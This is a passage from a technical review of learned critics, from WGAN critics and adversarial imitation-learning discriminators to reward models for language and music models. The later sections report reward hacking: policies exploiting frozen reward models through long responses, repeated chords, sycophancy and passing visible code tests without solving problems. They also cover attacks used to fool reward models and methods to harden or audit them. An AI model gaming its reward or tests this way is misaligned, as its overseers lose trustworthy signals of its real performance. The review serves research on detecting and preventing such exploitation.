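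They also trained a complete WGAN-GP on eight clusters of points in two dimensions. At the end of training, the actual distance was 6.92 times the adjusted estimate, so the error isn't limited to high-dimensional images. When they trained on faces, the WGAN-GP loss didn't fall even though the images improved, which weakens Arjovsky and colleagues' case for monitoring the loss.

### Guiding a generator without measuring the distance

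WGAN-GP still produced good images, the best of any method in Mallasto and colleagues' comparison on faces. The far more accurate c-transform produced blurry faces that looked like averages of several people, and weight clipping hadn't produced anything meaningful by the end of the run.

Stanczuk and colleagues argue that estimating the Wasserstein distance accurately is harmful, because it compares images pixel by pixel. By this measure, a photograph taken in different light can be further from the original than a picture of something else. They also calculated the average distance from small batches of real faces to three other batches. A batch that repeated the average face was closer, at 47.91, than another batch of real faces, so a generator that made perfect faces would do worse than one that made the same blurred face every time. A batch of blurry faces, each representing a cluster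 of similar photographs, was closer still, at 39.44.

Part of the problem is that small batches give poor estimates of the distance between whole distributions. But the images stayed blurry when Stanczuk and colleagues switched to a related distance that needs far fewer samples. So a critic that measures the Wasserstein distance inaccurately can guide a generator better than one that measures it accurately. The researchers credit WGAN-GP's success partly to its limit on the critic's slope, which also helped an ordinary GAN in their tests, and partly to well-chosen settings.

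This is a good defence of WGAN-GP as a way to train generators, but it gives up the only precise account of what the critic's scores mean. Stanczuk and colleagues plausibly suggest that the critic learns a more flexible notion of similarity than pixel distance, but they don't establish which images it would score correctly.

*On the regularization of Wasserstein GANs* shows by example that a critic can measure the Wasserstein distance perfectly and still rank individual outputs wrongly. In a smaller version of that example, the real examples are at 0 and 3 on a number line, and the generated ones are at −1 and 6. The matching with the least total movement takes −1 to 0 and 6 to 3, an average distance of 2. The critic c(x) = −|x| has a slope limit of 1, and its scores average −1.5 on the real examples and −3.5 on the generated ones, a difference of exactly 2. But it gives the generated output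 at −1 a higher score (−1) than the real example at 3 (−3). According to the paper, this isn't a major problem for GAN training in practice, since further updates might correct such rankings once fewer outputs lie far to the right, but a frozen critic would keep them.

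## Are imitation rewards from regularized discriminators reliable?

An image discriminator can misrank some images without much harm, as long as the generator ends up making good ones. In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), however, the discriminator's score is the policy's only reward. *Lipschitzness Is All You Need to Tame Off-Policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis, 2020) points out that GAIL learns a measure of similarity between policy and expert instead of trying to recover the reward behind the expert's behaviour. The policy and expert can differ in ways unrelated to skill.

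### How irrelevant features take over

The discriminator's turn to irrelevant differences as the policy improves, which Żołna and colleagues describe, can happen even under a strict slope limit. Suppose that the discriminator receives two numbers, one describing how a robot arm moves and one giving the brightness of the picture. Let the expert's average exceed the policy's by m in movement and by b in brightness. The linear critic with a Lipschitz constant of 1 that best separates the two has the weights

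(m, b) / √(m² + b²)

Early in training, with m = 3 and b = 1, the weights are 0.95 for movement and 0.32 for brightness. Once the policy has almost caught up in movement, with m = 0.1, the weights are 0.10 and nearly 1. The critic's slope is 1 in both cases, but a given improvement in movement raises the reward by about a tenth as much in the second. Halving the slope limit would halve both weights and leave their ratio unchanged.

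A slope limit can also make the problem worse, because the features share a fixed amount of slope. If the irrelevant difference is ten times as large as the difference in movement, it accounts for 99 percent of the gap in scores. Żołna and colleagues give another reason why generic regularization can't solve the problem. To reward lifting a block, a discriminator has to use the blocks' positions. It should ignore only the positions of blocks that don't matter, and a general penalty doesn't distinguish those from the others.

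### Lifting a cube among other blocks

Żołna and colleagues tested this with simulated robot arms that learned from 64-by-64-pixel camera images. People recorded 100 demonstrations for each experiment by steering the arm. The tasks were lifting a red cube, putting it in a box, stacking it on a blue cube and stacking a banana. In harder versions of the lifting task, the policy's gripper was a different colour from the one in the demonstrations, or two irrelevant blocks lay on the table.

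They compared plain GAIL with two modified versions. The first, actor early stopping, ends an episode once the discriminator's scores suggest that the policy has succeeded. This puts fewer frames of successful behaviour into the discriminator's training data with the label "policy". The second, Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning (TRAIL), adds a constraint to early stopping. It uses two sets of frames, the first ten (a second or less) from each demonstration and the first ten from each of the policy's episodes. Neither the expert nor the policy has done much of the task by then, so any difference between the two sets is probably irrelevant to the task. TRAIL penalizes the discriminator if it separates the two sets better than chance.

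Every discriminator in the main experiments also trained on augmented images, with random changes to colour, brightness, position and angle. An appendix gives the best scores from the first 12 hours of training, with and without this augmentation:

| Task | Method | With augmentation | Without augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting | GAIL with early stopping | about 165 | about 115 |
| Lifting | TRAIL | about 155 | about 165 |
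| Lifting with extra blocks | GAIL with early stopping | about 30 | about 5 |
| Lifting with extra blocks | TRAIL | about 180 | about 10 |

The scores come from the true task reward, which is 1 when the arm has completed the task and 0 otherwise. The policies never received this reward. Plain GAIL learned the simple lifting task, though less well than the other two methods, and failed when extra blocks were added. In an even harder version with both the extra blocks and the changed robot, GAIL made no progress, while TRAIL eventually did better than copying the expert's actions.

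TRAIL had no advantage on the simple task, and with the extra blocks it needed augmentation as much as the method it was compared with. The constraint and the augmentation seem to solve different problems. Żołna and colleagues also tried spectral normalization, which did slightly better than plain GAIL but still failed with the extra blocks.

With the extra blocks, the discriminators reached perfect accuracy by memorizing the blocks' starting positions in all 100 demonstrations. To check this, Żołna and colleagues started the policy's training episodes from the same positions, so that the positions no longer distinguished the expert from the policy. GAIL with early stopping then did much better. The team also recorded 25 held-out demonstrations. The early-stopping discriminator's scores approached 1 on the training demonstrations but were below 0.5 on the held-out ones, while TRAIL's were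 similar on both.

The held-out test would not reveal reliance on the gripper's colour, which is the same in every demonstration.

One result qualifies the claim that generic measures can't help. A discriminator built on fixed random image features, which can't learn to look for particular details, did reasonably well with the extra blocks. With early stopping, it beat copying the expert's actions, though TRAIL did clearly better. So restricting what a discriminator can learn may reduce its use of irrelevant features, even when the restriction doesn't target them.

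### Uninformative rewards and exploited ones

The policy can't repaint its gripper, so a reward based on the gripper's colour is uninformative but not exploitable.

Żołna and colleagues simulated the extreme case with an "oracle" that gave expert frames a reward of 1 and the policy's frames 0, whatever the policy did. Agents trained this way still got about half of TRAIL's score on the simple lifting task, but scored less than 5 with the extra blocks. Their partial success on the simple task probably came from replaying the demonstrations, which let the learning algorithm learn that the expert's actions led to reward. A moderately successful policy is therefore weak evidence that its discriminator learned anything about the task.

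Exploitation requires a feature that the policy can influence. *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* describes how a policy then optimizes the irrelevant features, which moves its behaviour further from the expert's. If the arm can push the extra blocks, it could in principle earn reward by arranging them as in a demonstration, although Żołna and colleagues don't describe this happening.

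In *AMP* (2021), which trains simulated characters to imitate recorded human motion, the gradient penalty was the most vital component of the system, but a policy could still settle for the wrong behaviour. When the researchers removed velocities from the discriminator's input, a character that was supposed to learn a roll tended to hold a fixed pose on the ground. Consecutive poses still contained some information about speed, but apparently not in a form that the discriminator used well enough. A pose from a roll looks right in a single frame, so further co-training can't simply mark it as fake without also penalizing the expert. With velocities restored, the discriminator could distinguish a roll from a held pose.

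The incentive to prolong an episode, described earlier, can lead to a useful skill by accident. If a discriminator has learned nothing and outputs 0.5 for every input, a simulated robot rewarded with −log(1 − D) still receives a total reward of 693 for staying upright for 1,000 steps, but only 35 if it falls after 50. With log D as the reward, the robot would do best to fall immediately.

Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, found signs of this in common benchmarks. In five of their ten tasks, episodes vary in length and longer ones usually mean better behaviour. On those tasks, the always-positive reward did much better than the alternatives until the researchers added an explicit end state, which let the discriminator score the ending of an episode too. They concluded that without this end state, much of the learning came from the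 bias towards long episodes. The policies were exploiting the reward, but this looked like success on the benchmark because staying upright also raised the true score.

### Where a gradient penalty is enough

The strongest evidence for stabilizers comes from off-policy methods, which store earlier behaviour and train on it again, whereas on-policy methods learn only from the current policy's behaviour. Reusing old behaviour saves a great deal of simulator time but makes training more fragile. Blondé and colleagues tested an off-policy version of GAIL on six simulated bodies, from a pendulum to a humanoid with 17 controls. They gave it at most ten demonstrations from a trained policy and kept every twentieth step, about 500 state-action pairs in all.

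Without a gradient penalty, the policies collected almost no true reward. Spectral normalization helped slightly. Adding label smoothing, which replaces the target of 1 for expert examples with a random number between 0.7 and 1.2, helped much more, but the policies still fell far short of the expert. With the gradient penalty, they came close to the expert, and further measures added little. Blondé and colleagues conclude that the penalty is empirically "necessary and sufficient" for near-expert performance in their setting.

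They attribute this to an "overfitting cascade". An overfitted discriminator gives high rewards only in narrow peaks around the expert's examples. An off-policy method trains a second network to predict future reward, partly from its own earlier predictions, so a peak in the reward becomes a peak in the predictions. The policy then overfits to that peak. The penalty prevents this by flattening the reward around the expert's examples. On-policy GAIL averages rewards over whole episodes, which dilutes the peaks, and it worked without the penalty. Two of the five bodies even learned faster without it, although the humanoid did best with it.

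The penalty steadies the loss curves and also makes the reward easier to learn from, and the policies improved as measured by true return. But Blondé and colleagues caution that a reward that has stopped changing "does not guarantee that the desired equilibrium has been reached", because the discriminator may have overfitted.

Orsini and colleagues challenged the claim that regularizing the discriminator is necessary. They trained more than 500,000 agents while varying over 50 design choices, including four reinforcement-learning algorithms and seven ways to regularize the discriminator. On the four easiest tasks, all of which Blondé and colleagues had also used, they got excellent results with no explicit regularizer. Regularization helped on harder tasks. Spectral normalization was best overall, and dropout and weight decay did about as well as the gradient penalty.

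Much of the disagreement comes from tuning. According to Orsini and colleagues, the earlier study used a single configuration, while they searched for settings that suited each regularizer. Unregularized discriminators worked best with a learning rate of 0.000001, at least a hundred times lower than the policy's. A discriminator that learns this slowly is less likely to form sharp peaks, so the low rate may act as a regularizer. In a later version of their paper, Blondé and colleagues replied that dropout and weight decay also limit the discriminator's slope, though less directly. Both studies therefore support restraining the discriminator, but a gradient penalty isn't the only way to do it.

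### Why the block-lifting results were so different

Neither study contradicts TRAIL, because their discriminators had much less irrelevant information to use:

| Study | Discriminator's input | Demonstrations | Differences unrelated to skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blondé and colleagues | Body measurements and actions | Up to 10, from a trained policy | Few |
| Orsini and colleagues | Body and object measurements, usually with actions | 11 per task, from trained policies or people | Few, except in the tasks with human demonstrations |
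| Żołna and colleagues | Camera images | 100, from people | Block positions, gripper colour |

When the input consists of joint angles and speeds, almost every number describes the behaviour that the policy has to imitate. A discriminator can still overfit to 500 examples, but the input contains no visual background for it to use. *The Magical Benchmark for Robust Imitation* (2020) adds that starting conditions vary so little in the standard tasks that researchers are in effect testing policies in the demonstration setting. Such tasks rarely contain an irrelevant feature that separates the expert from the policy, and they don't test whether a reward would fail in a new setting.

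Orsini and colleagues had human demonstrations for two tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail with a simulated hand, which are closer to TRAIL's tasks. People decided when they had finished, while the policy's episodes always lasted 200 steps, so the policy may have had to make similar movements at a different speed. With human demonstrations, the discriminator did better when it received only states, although for most tasks with artificial demonstrations it did better when it received actions too. Orsini and colleagues suspect the difference in speed was the cause. If they are right, removing a misleading input helped, which is closer to TRAIL's approach than to a slope penalty.

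Learning from human demonstrations also required more regularization, smaller discriminators and lower learning rates. The best regularizer for these demonstrations was a loss that treats the policy's behaviour as unlabelled instead of as entirely bad. Like early stopping, this loss avoids training the discriminator to distinguish a policy's successes from the expert's. Orsini and colleagues were reluctant to generalize because only two tasks used human demonstrations.

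The comparison is also incomplete because Żołna and colleagues tried spectral normalization but not a gradient penalty. Spectral normalization had done poorly in Blondé and colleagues' experiments too, where a gradient penalty worked much better. A gradient penalty might have improved the block-lifting results by making it harder for the discriminator to memorize 100 positions. It is less likely to have helped with the gripper's colour, because a discriminator can recognize a large, consistent colour difference even if its output changes gradually.

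### What C-GAIL makes stable

*C-GAIL* (Luo, Pearce and colleagues, 2024) presents a more recent stabilizer, designed specifically for GAIL. It first proves that the original method can't settle at the intended result, where the policy matches the expert and the discriminator outputs ½ everywhere. GAIL gives the policy a bonus for randomness to keep it exploring, and this bonus remains when the discriminator no longer prefers any action. Suppose the expert chooses one action 90 percent of the time and another 10 percent. At the intended result, both actions get the same imitation reward, but the bonus is 0.11 for the common action and 2.30 for the rare one. The policy therefore drifts away from the expert.

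Luo and colleagues treated this as a problem in control theory, the study of how to steer a changing system towards a desired state. They designed one correction for the policy and one for the discriminator, and proved that together these make the intended result locally stable in a simplified task with a single step. The policy's correction requires the expert's action probabilities, which nobody has in practice. The usable version keeps only the discriminator's correction, a penalty of

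(k/2) · (D − ½)²

averaged over expert and policy examples. They acknowledge that this version has no convergence guarantee, even in the one-step task.

The penalty still worked well when added to an off-policy version of GAIL. It reduced the oscillation of the true return about tenfold on a simulated ant and more than threefold on a two-legged walker, and a one-legged hopper learned five times as fast. Luo and colleagues also measured the Wasserstein distance between the states that the expert and the policy visited. By the end of training, this distance was less than half as large with the penalty on all five bodies. That measurement doesn't depend on the discriminator, so it is good evidence that the policies imitated the expert more closely.

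The penalty does not, however, help the discriminator choose better features. If an input is nine times as common among expert examples as among the policy's, the best discriminator without the penalty outputs 0.9, for a reward of 2.30. With k = 10, the strongest setting that Luo and colleagues tested, it outputs about 0.62, for a reward of 0.97. An input that is equally common in both gets 0.69 with or without the penalty. The advantage therefore shrinks from 1.61 to 0.27, whether the first input is more common among expert examples because of a skilful grip or because of the gripper's colour. Smaller differences in reward give the policy less reason to switch abruptly between behaviours, which may be why training is more stable. But the rewards still rank inputs in the same order, so a new policy that optimized the frozen discriminator would still pursue the same features.

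### Reusing an imitation reward

Robotics researchers usually avoid the problem of a frozen discriminator by training a new one. *Learning Context-Aware Motion Priors for Humanoid Control* (2026) still builds on the AMP discriminator and the reward −log(1 − D), and keeps updating the discriminator during training. In *FMP*, Cheng, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2026) list the drawbacks of this approach, which are that every new policy needs its own discriminator and that training it requires access to all the motion data.

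FMP replaces the discriminator with a generative model trained only on human motion, which then stays frozen. At each step it takes the robot's last 0.2 seconds of movement, x, and blends it with random noise ε:

(1 − τ)·ε + τ·x

The model then removes the noise, which produces a similar movement that is closer to the human recordings. The robot's reward is highest when its movement is close to this reference. The setting τ, usually between 0.4 and 0.8, controls how much of the robot's movement the reference keeps. If τ were 1, the reference would equal the robot's own movement and every movement would get full reward.

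The model is never trained to separate a policy from an expert, so its training doesn't push it to pick up irrelevant differences between them. Cheng and colleagues used one frozen model as a reward for several tasks, and the policies they trained with FMP worked on a real humanoid robot without further training. This is encouraging evidence that a learned imitation reward can remain reliable when new policies are optimized against it. But each policy also had a task reward, which limits how far it could drift towards movements that only score well on the imitation reward. Standing still, for example, could look perfectly natural for 0.2 seconds. In tennis, a well-formed swing at the wrong moment also looks natural, and the frozen model produced both forehand and backhand strokes only when it was also given task information, such as the time until the ball arrived.

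*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests this more directly by learning a reward from demonstrations and optimizing a separate policy for it under each of several sets of physical dynamics. It then measures how far the worst of these policies falls short of the best possible one. Testing under several sets of dynamics matters because a policy could do well under the dynamics where the reward was learned, even if the reward has a serious error that shows up under others. The comparison includes GAIL, trained under a single set of dynamics. Because the true reward is known, the experiment also measures the error in the learned reward directly, ignoring any constant added to all its values.

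The usual benchmarks give researchers little reason to build rewards that would pass such a test. Orsini and colleagues tested two discriminator changes that Fu and colleagues had introduced to make rewards transferable. One made little difference to the policies' scores, and the other lowered them significantly. Orsini and colleagues note that the changes were never meant to speed up learning, but anyone who chose a method by its score in the original environment would have left them out.

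## Does the same gap appear when language and media models are trained against learned critics?

Developers usually train language models against a frozen critic. They train a reward model to score responses, often using people's choices between pairs of responses, then freeze it and use reinforcement learning to train a policy to write high-scoring responses. Policies often exploit the reward model, a problem called reward hacking. Since 2025, several groups have kept training the critic alongside the policy, as in GAIL, and others have tried to make the critic harder to exploit before freezing it. Both approaches have reduced exploitation. But researchers have rarely frozen a co-trained critic at the end of a run and trained a new policy against it, so we know much less about the critics than about the policies.

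### A frozen discriminator and a co-trained one

Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, compared the two arrangements directly. They trained small language models to imitate a larger one, GPT-5-Chat, from its written responses alone. Their discriminator starts as a copy of the policy with an extra output for a score. For each prompt, it learns to score GPT-5-Chat's response above the policy's, and the policy's reward is the score of its own response. Both networks are warmed up first: the policy copies GPT-5-Chat's responses, and the discriminator learns to tell the two models apart. The gain over copying alone depended on the discriminator's warm-up. On an automatic evaluation, a policy with 7 billion parameters scored 50.8 with the full method but 49.0 without that warm-up, slightly below the 49.2 of a policy that had only copied responses.

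For comparison, Chi and colleagues trained another discriminator on the outputs of a policy held fixed after its warm-up. They then froze this discriminator and trained the policy against it. After about 300 steps, the policy was writing responses of up to 1,300 tokens (words or parts of words) that looked very different from GPT-5-Chat's. The policy co-trained with its discriminator showed no sign of this over thousands of steps.

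This is good evidence that continued updates protect the policy, but it doesn't show that co-training produces a more resistant discriminator. The co-trained discriminator had learned from many versions of the policy instead of one, and it was also still learning, so either difference could explain the result. Separating these explanations would require freezing the co-trained discriminator at the end and training a new policy against it, which Chi and colleagues don't report doing. They also chose their final checkpoints partly by whether the responses had an acceptable length, so the final scores don't show whether other checkpoints had begun to drift in the same way.

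### Why a perfect discriminator can fail once it is frozen

Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, work out what the best discriminator of this kind would learn. For a given prompt, it gives a response y the score

r(y) = log[p(y) / g(y)] + a constant

where p(y) is the probability that the larger model writes y, and g(y) is the probability that the policy does. The score therefore measures how much more often the larger model writes a response than the policy does, which isn't the same as how good the response is.

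Suppose the larger model rambles in 1 percent of its responses and the policy in 0.01 percent. A rambling response then scores log 100, or 4.6, higher than one that both models write equally often. If the discriminator were frozen at this point, the policy could get the most reward by rambling every time. With co-training, the advantage disappears once the policy rambles in 1 percent of its responses, and becomes a disadvantage of 2.3 at 10 percent. So the frozen discriminator in Chi and colleagues' experiment could have failed even if it had been trained perfectly.

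Co-training has its own weakness, because a discriminator that learns only from the policy's latest responses can get worse at detecting earlier faults. Ma and colleagues give the example of a policy that switches from made-up answers to unhelpful refusals. The discriminator then gets almost no new examples of made-up answers and may stop penalizing them, although the policy could still produce them. Their remedy fills half of each discriminator batch with comparisons from a pool of recent ones, while the policy still learns only from its latest responses.

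The pool also makes the reward change less when the policy changes suddenly. In another of their examples, the larger model gives one type of answer 80 percent of the time and the policy gives it 20 percent of the time, so the best discriminator scores it 2.77 above the alternative. If half the comparison answers instead come from earlier policies that gave this type half the time, the difference falls to 2.01.

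In the experiments, the accuracy of the discriminator trained only on the latest responses fell below chance six times, meaning it preferred the policy's responses to the larger model's more often than not. With the pool, this happened only once. The pool also improved the policies' results by 1 to 2 percentage points across several automatic judges and benchmarks. The drops in accuracy are what we would expect if the discriminator were forgetting, but they don't prove that the policy had returned to an old fault. Showing that would require comparing the policy's responses during a drop with its earlier ones.

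### Updating a reward model that checks answers

Mathematical problems make exploitation easier to detect, because the final answer is either right or wrong. In *Cooper*, Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to estimate whether a policy's solution is right, given the problem and the correct answer. They then compared a frozen copy with one they kept updating.

The method is stable mainly because the reward model is trained on reliable labels. Each update uses one correct solution and one incorrect one. The policy produces the correct solution, and a rule-based program confirms its answer. On a test set, 345 of the 360 solutions the program accepted were correct, though it also rejected another 204 correct ones. A second language model creates the incorrect solution by rewriting the correct one so that it ends in a wrong answer.

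Hong and colleagues tested two small policies on five sets of mathematical problems. The average accuracies, calculated here from the five individual scores, were:

| Reward during training | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 54.6% | 38.5% |
| Rule-based program alone | 57.5% | 42.2% |
| Frozen reward model | 29.2% | 24.8% |
| Updated reward model (Cooper) | 58.0% | 42.7% |

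(The paper gives an average of 38.91 percent for the first policy with the frozen reward model, which doesn't match the five scores.)

With the frozen reward model, the training reward jumped to nearly its maximum of 1.0, while accuracy on test problems collapsed. Anyone watching only the reward would have thought the policy had learned to solve almost every problem. With the updated model, the reward stayed around 0.5.

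The two reward models had nearly the same accuracy on a standard benchmark, yet they led to policies that differed by almost 29 percentage points. The frozen model judged 89.4 percent of solutions correctly, and the updated one stayed at about 89.7 percent throughout training. Hong and colleagues reasonably present the steady accuracy as evidence that the updates did no harm, but it also means that an ordinary accuracy test would not have predicted the difference between the policies.

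It is less clear why the updates worked. Hong and colleagues say that the reward model adapts as the policy changes, which removes opportunities to exploit it. However, its incorrect examples come from the second language model, so the reward model never trains on the wrong solutions that the policy uses to fool it. The pairs may have helped by teaching the reward model to check the final answer, since the two solutions in a pair are otherwise similar. Or the policy may have had too little time to learn any one exploit before the scores changed. The rule-based program alone did almost as well as Cooper, so the method may work mostly by keeping the reward model's judgments close to those of the program, and few other tasks have such a reliable checker.

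### Stabilizers and shortcuts in learning to reason

*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) trains a policy and a critic together without such a checker, using only worked solutions from people or other language models. The critic learns to score the steps of a solution, building on Fu and colleagues' method for learning reusable rewards.

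The training setup uses three stabilizers. Replay buffers keep examples from the 50 most recent batches, the critic gets three updates for every policy update, and clipping limits how large a reward can be. The critic also trains for 250 steps before co-training begins.

Even with all of these, the results depended heavily on how often the critic gave a score. These were one policy's accuracies on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems:

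| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Copying the worked solutions | 70.1% |
| One score per solution | 85.8% |
| One score every 15 tokens | 78.8% |
| A score for every token | 38.4% |

Fanconi and colleagues also describe runs in which the learned reward rose but accuracy on held-out questions did not. This happened more often when the critic gave more scores per solution, and they suggest that its mistakes on individual tokens made the reward noisy. Noise alone could ruin a policy without any exploitation, but in these runs the reward rose while accuracy didn't, so the critic was exploitable in this report's sense even though it was still being updated.

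The clipping made little difference. In a test with a smaller policy, six clipping settings gave accuracies between 52 and 58 percent, and the setting with no clipping was one of the two best. The choice of the critic's training examples mattered much more. When the critic learned to tell expert solutions from the policy's, another small policy reached 31 percent accuracy. When the policy's solutions counted as good examples if their answers agreed with the expert's, accuracy rose to 56 percent, and the correlation between reward and correctness rose from 0.18 to 0.47.

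Adding expert solutions with deliberate mistakes raised this correlation to 0.54 and reduced the correlation between reward and format from 0.28 to 0.11. As with Żołna and colleagues' robot arms, the critic's reward improved once it could no longer use misleading differences to tell its two sets of examples apart.

When Fanconi and colleagues used their finished critics to choose the best of 16 solutions, accuracy was higher than with random choice in 26 of 27 cases. The largest improvement came from the critic whose token-by-token scores had produced the policy with 38.4 percent accuracy. Choosing with that critic raised that policy's accuracy to 55.7 percent. So a critic can rank a few ordinary solutions well and still be a poor reward for hundreds of training steps. Training can make a rare mistake common, whereas choosing among 16 solutions can only select mistakes that already occur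 in them.

### A second critic for live music

In live music, a policy can exploit a critic without producing anything that sounds wrong. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (Wu, Brade and colleagues, 2025) trained policies to play chords along with a melody without knowing the upcoming notes. The main reward came from frozen models that score how well the chords and melody fit together. Policies learned to repeat a few simple chords that fit almost anything, which earned high rewards but bored the musicians who played with them.

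Wu and colleagues kept this frozen reward and added a co-trained discriminator, which learns to tell the policy's chord sequences from those in real songs. The discriminator gives the policy a reward of −log(1 − D), as in the imitation-learning methods described earlier. For the first 200 steps, the discriminator is updated once for every five policy updates. After that, it is updated only when the average reward it gives the policy, over the last three policy updates, is above 1.0, which corresponds to a discriminator output of about 0.63. This is meant to stop the discriminator from becoming too good for the policy to learn from. Training also uses label smoothing to reduce overfitting.

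Under this schedule, the policy often trains against a frozen discriminator, but if it finds an exploit, the higher score soon triggers new updates. The discriminator receives only the chords, so a natural sequence would get the same score under any melody. The frozen reward therefore has to catch chords that don't fit the melody, while the discriminator catches repetition that the frozen reward misses.

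In simulation, the policy trained with the discriminator played more varied chords than an otherwise identical policy trained without it, and the chords still fitted the melody. This was also true on a collection of songs it hadn't trained on. Wu and colleagues measured fit by how often the melody note belonged to the chord, which doesn't depend on any critic. Their measure of variety is less independent, because it uses part of one of the frozen reward models.

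Twelve experienced musicians also played with the system and rated it significantly higher than an earlier one for how quickly it adapted and how much control they felt they had. One complained that the earlier system "just keeps giving me the same two chords". However, the earlier system had also trained on fewer songs and without a bonus for randomness, so the ratings don't isolate the effect of the discriminator.

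### Hardening a reward model before freezing it

In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) took the opposite approach. They made reward models harder to fool, then froze them before training new policies against them. They also tested two kinds of model that search engines use to rank documents, because all three kinds of model score text and an attacker can try to raise the scores.

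A reward model learns from pairs in which people or other judges preferred one response to another. To attack it, Tamber and colleagues edited the rejected response to make it score higher than the preferred one. One attack made crude changes, such as swapping letters or deleting words. Another used the reward model's gradients to choose replacement words, and a third used a separate language model to suggest plausible ones. These attacks tested 256 edited versions at each step, for up to 512 steps. In a further test, the researchers inserted an unrelated sentence into the preferred response and counted a failure if its score went up.

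The hardened reward models were trained on edited responses as well as ordinary ones. When a single edit raised a response's score, the loss grew with the square of the increase. One type of hardening instead added a small, deliberately harmful change to the numbers that represent each word inside the model. The "combined" version used several of these methods at once.

Tamber and colleagues also varied the strength of the hardening. The next table shows their results for 3-billion-parameter reward models trained against crude edits. Development loss is the reward model's ordinary loss, without the extra penalty, on pairs it didn't train on.

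| Strength of hardening | Development loss | Average benchmark accuracy | Successful attacks with crude edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.184 | 63.3% | 93.3% |
| Low | 0.176 | 62.7% | 87.3% |
| Medium | 0.174 | 63.0% | 67.0% |
| High | 0.182 | 63.6% | 29.7% |

Development loss improved and then got worse, while resistance to the attack kept increasing and accuracy barely changed. Selecting the reward model with the lowest development loss would have meant picking the medium one, which the attack fooled more than twice as often as the strongest.

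Tamber and colleagues kept only the test prompts for which every reward model scored the preferred response above all the rejected ones. Each model was therefore 100 percent accurate before the attack. Afterward, their failure rates ranged from 29.7 to 93.3 percent.

### From attacks to new policies

An attack that swaps letters until a text becomes gibberish isn't much like a policy that writes whole responses, so Tamber and colleagues also trained 8-billion-parameter policies using reward models of the same size. One reward model had no hardening, and the others had combined hardening at medium or high strength. All stayed frozen during training. A KL penalty discouraged each policy from moving far from its starting model's word probabilities.

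Another language model then compared the resulting policies' responses to 1,774 prompts. The last two columns give the percentages of comparisons each policy won and lost against the policy trained with the unhardened reward model. The rest were ties.

| Reward model | Development loss | Average accuracy | Won and lost, weaker KL penalty | Won and lost, stronger KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
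| Unhardened | 0.157 | 66.9% | – | – |
| Medium hardening | 0.154 | 67.8% | 46.3 and 42.6 | 46.1 and 39.9 |
| High hardening | 0.158 | 67.1% | 46.5 and 42.5 | 45.8 and 38.9 |

The most strongly hardened reward model had a slightly worse development loss than the unhardened one, yet the judge preferred the policies trained with it. This advantage was modest but statistically significant with both penalties. Medium and high hardening did not differ significantly, although medium hardening gave a clearly better development loss. Policies trained with the hardened reward models also stayed closer to the starting model.

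Development loss would have ranked these two reward models in the wrong order, and accuracy would have made them look almost equal. We shouldn't conclude that a worse development loss makes a better reward, because the losses differed only slightly (0.157 and 0.158) and the strongly hardened model was slightly more accurate.

Development loss is a poor measure of resistance partly because, like other tests on held-out data, it doesn't include a search for the critic's mistakes. The loss also depends on how confident the reward model is. Apart from weighting, a pair contributes

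log(1 + e^(−m))

where m is the preferred response's score minus the rejected one's. If m falls from 4 to 3, the loss for that pair rises from 0.018 to 0.049, although the reward model still ranks the responses correctly. Hardening may reduce these margins, because it penalizes the reward model when small changes raise a score. A slightly higher loss could then come from lower confidence and not from more mistakes.

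The evidence that hardening prevented exploitation in these training runs is indirect. Tamber and colleagues mostly measured resistance to attack on the smaller reward models, and they relied on a language model to judge the policies. The unhardened reward model didn't fail badly, since the judge preferred the policies trained with it to the starting model. Hardening's advantage was slightly larger under the stronger KL penalty, though this difference could easily be chance. If hardening helped only by preventing exploitation, its advantage should have been larger under the weaker penalty, which gave policies more freedom to exploit the reward.

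### Protection against one attack and not another

Hardening a model against one type of attack often did little against others. Training against word swaps didn't reliably protect it from inserted sentences, or the reverse. Training on small changes to the model's internal numbers sometimes made it more vulnerable. At both the lowest and highest strengths of this training, inserted sentences raised the preferred response's score about 4 percent of the time, up from 2.3 percent without hardening.

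The combined method gave the broadest protection, but the attack that used plausible replacement words still succeeded 97 percent of the time. The attack took an average of 83 steps, up from 49. Some of these edits may have improved the rejected response, so not every success was necessarily a mistake by the reward model.

A weak attack can also make a model look much safer than it is. Tamber and colleagues attacked one of their hardened search-engine models with up to 128 steps and succeeded 9 percent of the time. When they allowed up to 512 steps and tested more versions at each step, the success rate rose to 78 percent.

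Larger reward models weren't consistently harder to fool. The crude edits fooled the smallest of another developer's three models 86 percent of the time, the middle one 57 percent and the largest 84 percent. The developer had trained all three on 26 million pairs of responses, far more than Tamber and colleagues used for theirs.

### Training an auditor against an adversary

In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) combined co-training with a frozen critic. They trained one policy to exploit a frozen reward model while a second network, the auditor, learned to recognize its exploits. As in the music study, they updated the auditor regularly at first and later only when the policy was evading it. They also kept training it on earlier exploits that had been hard for it to recognize. They then froze the auditor and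 trained a new policy, reducing its reward whenever the auditor flagged likely exploitation.

They tested three kinds of exploitation. Sycophancy here means giving up a correct answer when a user disagrees, and code gaming means passing visible tests without solving the problem. The third was writing longer responses to get a higher score. With Llama-3.1-8B as the policy, the results were:

| Training | Sycophancy | Average length in tokens | Code gaming |
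|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% |
| Ordinary reward model | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% |
| Reward model retrained on the exploits | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% |
| Frozen auditor added | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% |

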